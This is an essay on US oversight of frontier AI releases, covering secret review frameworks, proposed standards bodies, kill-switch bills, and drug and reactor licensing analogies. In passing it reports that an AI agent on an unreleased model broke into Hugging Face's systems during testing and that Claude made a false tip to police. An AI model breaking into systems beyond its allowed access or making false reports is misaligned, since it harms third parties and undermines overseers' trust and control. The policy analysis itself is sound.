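Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer, argues that the voluntary review had become a compulsory licence in practice, and that nobody knew what a company had to do to get one. The complaint about unknown requirements still stands, but the essay was too pessimistic in predicting that the government would refuse every general release until it had a safety standard. Fable and GPT-5.6 both reached the public within weeks, before the government had finished its framework.

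The essay also points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a 30-day delay uses up about a sixth of it.

The White House finished its framework for testing AI models by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition from the left and the right has asked for its release. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the rules but most open-source developers have not, which makes it harder for smaller competitors to prepare.

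In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government has good reason to review such models but wants a formal process. The table compares the main features of such a process with what happened in 2026.

| Feature | Formal conditional approval | The US process in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published before anyone applies | A classified test and an unpublished framework |
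| Deadline | A maximum period, with a stated result when it ends | Up to 30 days, with no stated result when they end |
| Reasons | A written explanation based on the criteria | No specific details in the letter to Anthropic |
| Appeal | To a different authority | None under the executive order |
| Restoration | Conditions stated at the time of suspension | Negotiation |

The NRC's suspension of Diablo Canyon's licence also took effect immediately, but the NRC gave its reasons and listed the required checks in the order, which shows that a government can act quickly and still explain its decision.

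De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model if the review period runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This would stop officials from delaying a release by doing nothing. It could also let a dangerous model through if reviewers were short of staff or the developer was slow to give them access. The review period should start only when reviewers have everything they need, and one extension with written reasons would be reasonable.

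One argument for keeping the tests partly secret is security. Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests that the review's real use is to give the government a head start in exploiting and defending against new hacking abilities. Publishing the tests could reveal what American agencies can do, and would let developers train their models to pass.

These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but not the deadline, the kinds of ability that trigger a review, or the right to appeal. De Mooy notes that the government has long published export thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its methods classified. An AI threshold is harder to write because no single number measures hacking ability. Computing power is easy to measure before training begins, but later improvements can make a model much more capable without pushing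 it over the threshold. The government could still publish a computing threshold so that developers know when to expect a review, and use a secret test to decide the result.

The criteria for choosing partners are also unpublished, although about 100 organisations gained weeks of access to tools their competitors could not use.

### Who should be able to block a release

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. TechCentral reports that AI companies would fund the body, which would have government oversight and a board with a majority of independent members. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US.

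This order of events makes sense because the body would have to show that its tests work before it could block anyone. A company would also have less influence over the body than over an auditor it hires itself, since it could not take its business elsewhere. But a handful of companies would supply the body's whole budget. Hassabis modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and which most of them have to join. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that when compliance is voluntary, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

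The proposal would also leave the government's export powers in place. After the shutdown, the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that officials could use the same kind of order against any company they found inconvenient.

Amodei wants an FAA-style agency with the power to block releases. Such an agency could compel a developer to cooperate, and courts could review its decisions, but it might also be open to political pressure. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A developer on bad terms with the administration would need the agency to publish its criteria and offer a real way to appeal its decisions.

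Congress has also considered compulsory government review. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar companies from deploying an advanced AI system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, which is a weaker requirement than passing the tests.

Other bills would let developers release models without permission but allow the government to step in later. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Lori Trahan, one of the act's two main sponsors, is rewriting it. Her version would add audits of companies that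 use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) describes penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so the bill might not cover it when its track record is shortest.

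An emergency order also helps only if someone notices the danger in time. Anthropic took 72 days to notice Claude's false tip to the police. Review before release can catch some problems earlier, but it delays every covered model, including the safe ones. The two powers work best together, because reviewers will miss some dangers that only appear in use.

None of these bills had become law by 4 December. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to include. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. However, the White House accord he signed with AI companies in September acknowledges that its voluntary steps might later become law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'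 AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

Developers can also hold back a model themselves. On 28 September OpenAI postponed the release of Astra 6.1 because the model had not met the company's safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

### How far the comparison with drugs works

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell compare AI with drugs. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain experiments before the government will license its product. They doubt that a simple version would suit frontier AI.

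Approving an AI model is difficult partly because the product is hard to define. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, while a developer can change a model every week, and customers can connect it to tools the developer never tested. An approval would have to specify which changes require a new review.

The harms of a general-purpose AI model are also harder to list in advance than those of a drug. A drug trial can measure deaths and known side effects in a sample of patients, but nobody knows all the ways a general-purpose model might cause harm. Unlike a disease, a person who wants to misuse the model will deliberately look for cases the tests missed.

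Carpenter and Ezell also pointed out that several companies may share responsibility for one AI system, and that the risks can spread beyond the user. A patient who takes an experimental cancer drug accepts most of the risk, but if someone uses a model to attack a bank, the bank's customers suffer without having agreed to the risk.

An AI regulator could borrow from the FDA's accelerated approval by letting partners use a model early, on condition that the developer completes certain tests before general release. The regulator would have an advantage over the FDA, because a developer can see how people use a model that runs on its own servers, whereas a drug company can't watch its patients.

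### From training to published weights

US reactor licensing separates construction, low-power testing and full operation. AI development has roughly similar stages, but the danger does not increase in the same way.

| AI stage | Nearest reactor stage | Who can stop the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Construction | The developer |
| Internal use with tools and network access | Loading fuel and first tests | The developer, if it notices a problem |
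| Release to chosen partners | Low-power operation | The developer |
| General release on the developer's servers | Full operation | The developer, but many customers may depend on the model |
| Publication of the weights | None | Nobody |

An unreleased model can already do damage, unlike an unfinished reactor, which has no fuel. OpenAI disclosed in July that an AI agent running on one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. The first safety finding should therefore come before a developer gives a new model tools and a network connection, even if only employees will use it.

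Several current designs would miss the stage before release, when a company is testing a model or using it internally. The 30-day review under the executive order can take place after months of internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power goes further because it applies to a company's development work.

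Low-power reactor testing is also a poor analogy for releasing a model only to partners. Low power limits the worst accident a reactor can have, but a model with 100 customers has the same abilities as one with 100 million. Fewer people could misuse it, but a single thief or runaway agent could still do as much harm as in a full release. Limiting what the model can do, for example by removing its network access, would be a closer equivalent.

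Partner releases also provide little evidence about misuse by the public. If 100 organisations use a model and none misuses it, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 percent on the misuse rate. At that rate, three million of 100 million users would misuse the model. The true rate among partners is probably far lower, but they are carefully chosen and very unlike the people a regulator would worry about.

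Withdrawing a model after general release is technically easy, as the June shutdown showed, but it can disrupt customers' work. De Mooy notes that hospitals, banks and universities now depend on frontier models. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, so its customers could use those instead. A regulator could require developers to keep such a substitute ready.

Publishing a model's weights has no equivalent in reactor licensing. Once other people have copies, they can remove the safeguards, and no regulator can recall the model. Theft has much the same result, so a regulator would need to check the developer's security before training produces a model worth stealing.

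Publishing a model's weights should therefore require separate approval, based on stronger evidence than releasing the model on the developer's servers. The developer could first run the model there for several months and let outside testers try it with the safeguards removed. Open weights let many more researchers look for flaws and build defences, and Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that broad access makes AI more secure. But researchers can do little about a dangerous ability once everyone has it. An American approval rule also would not stop Chinese companies from publishing their own models.
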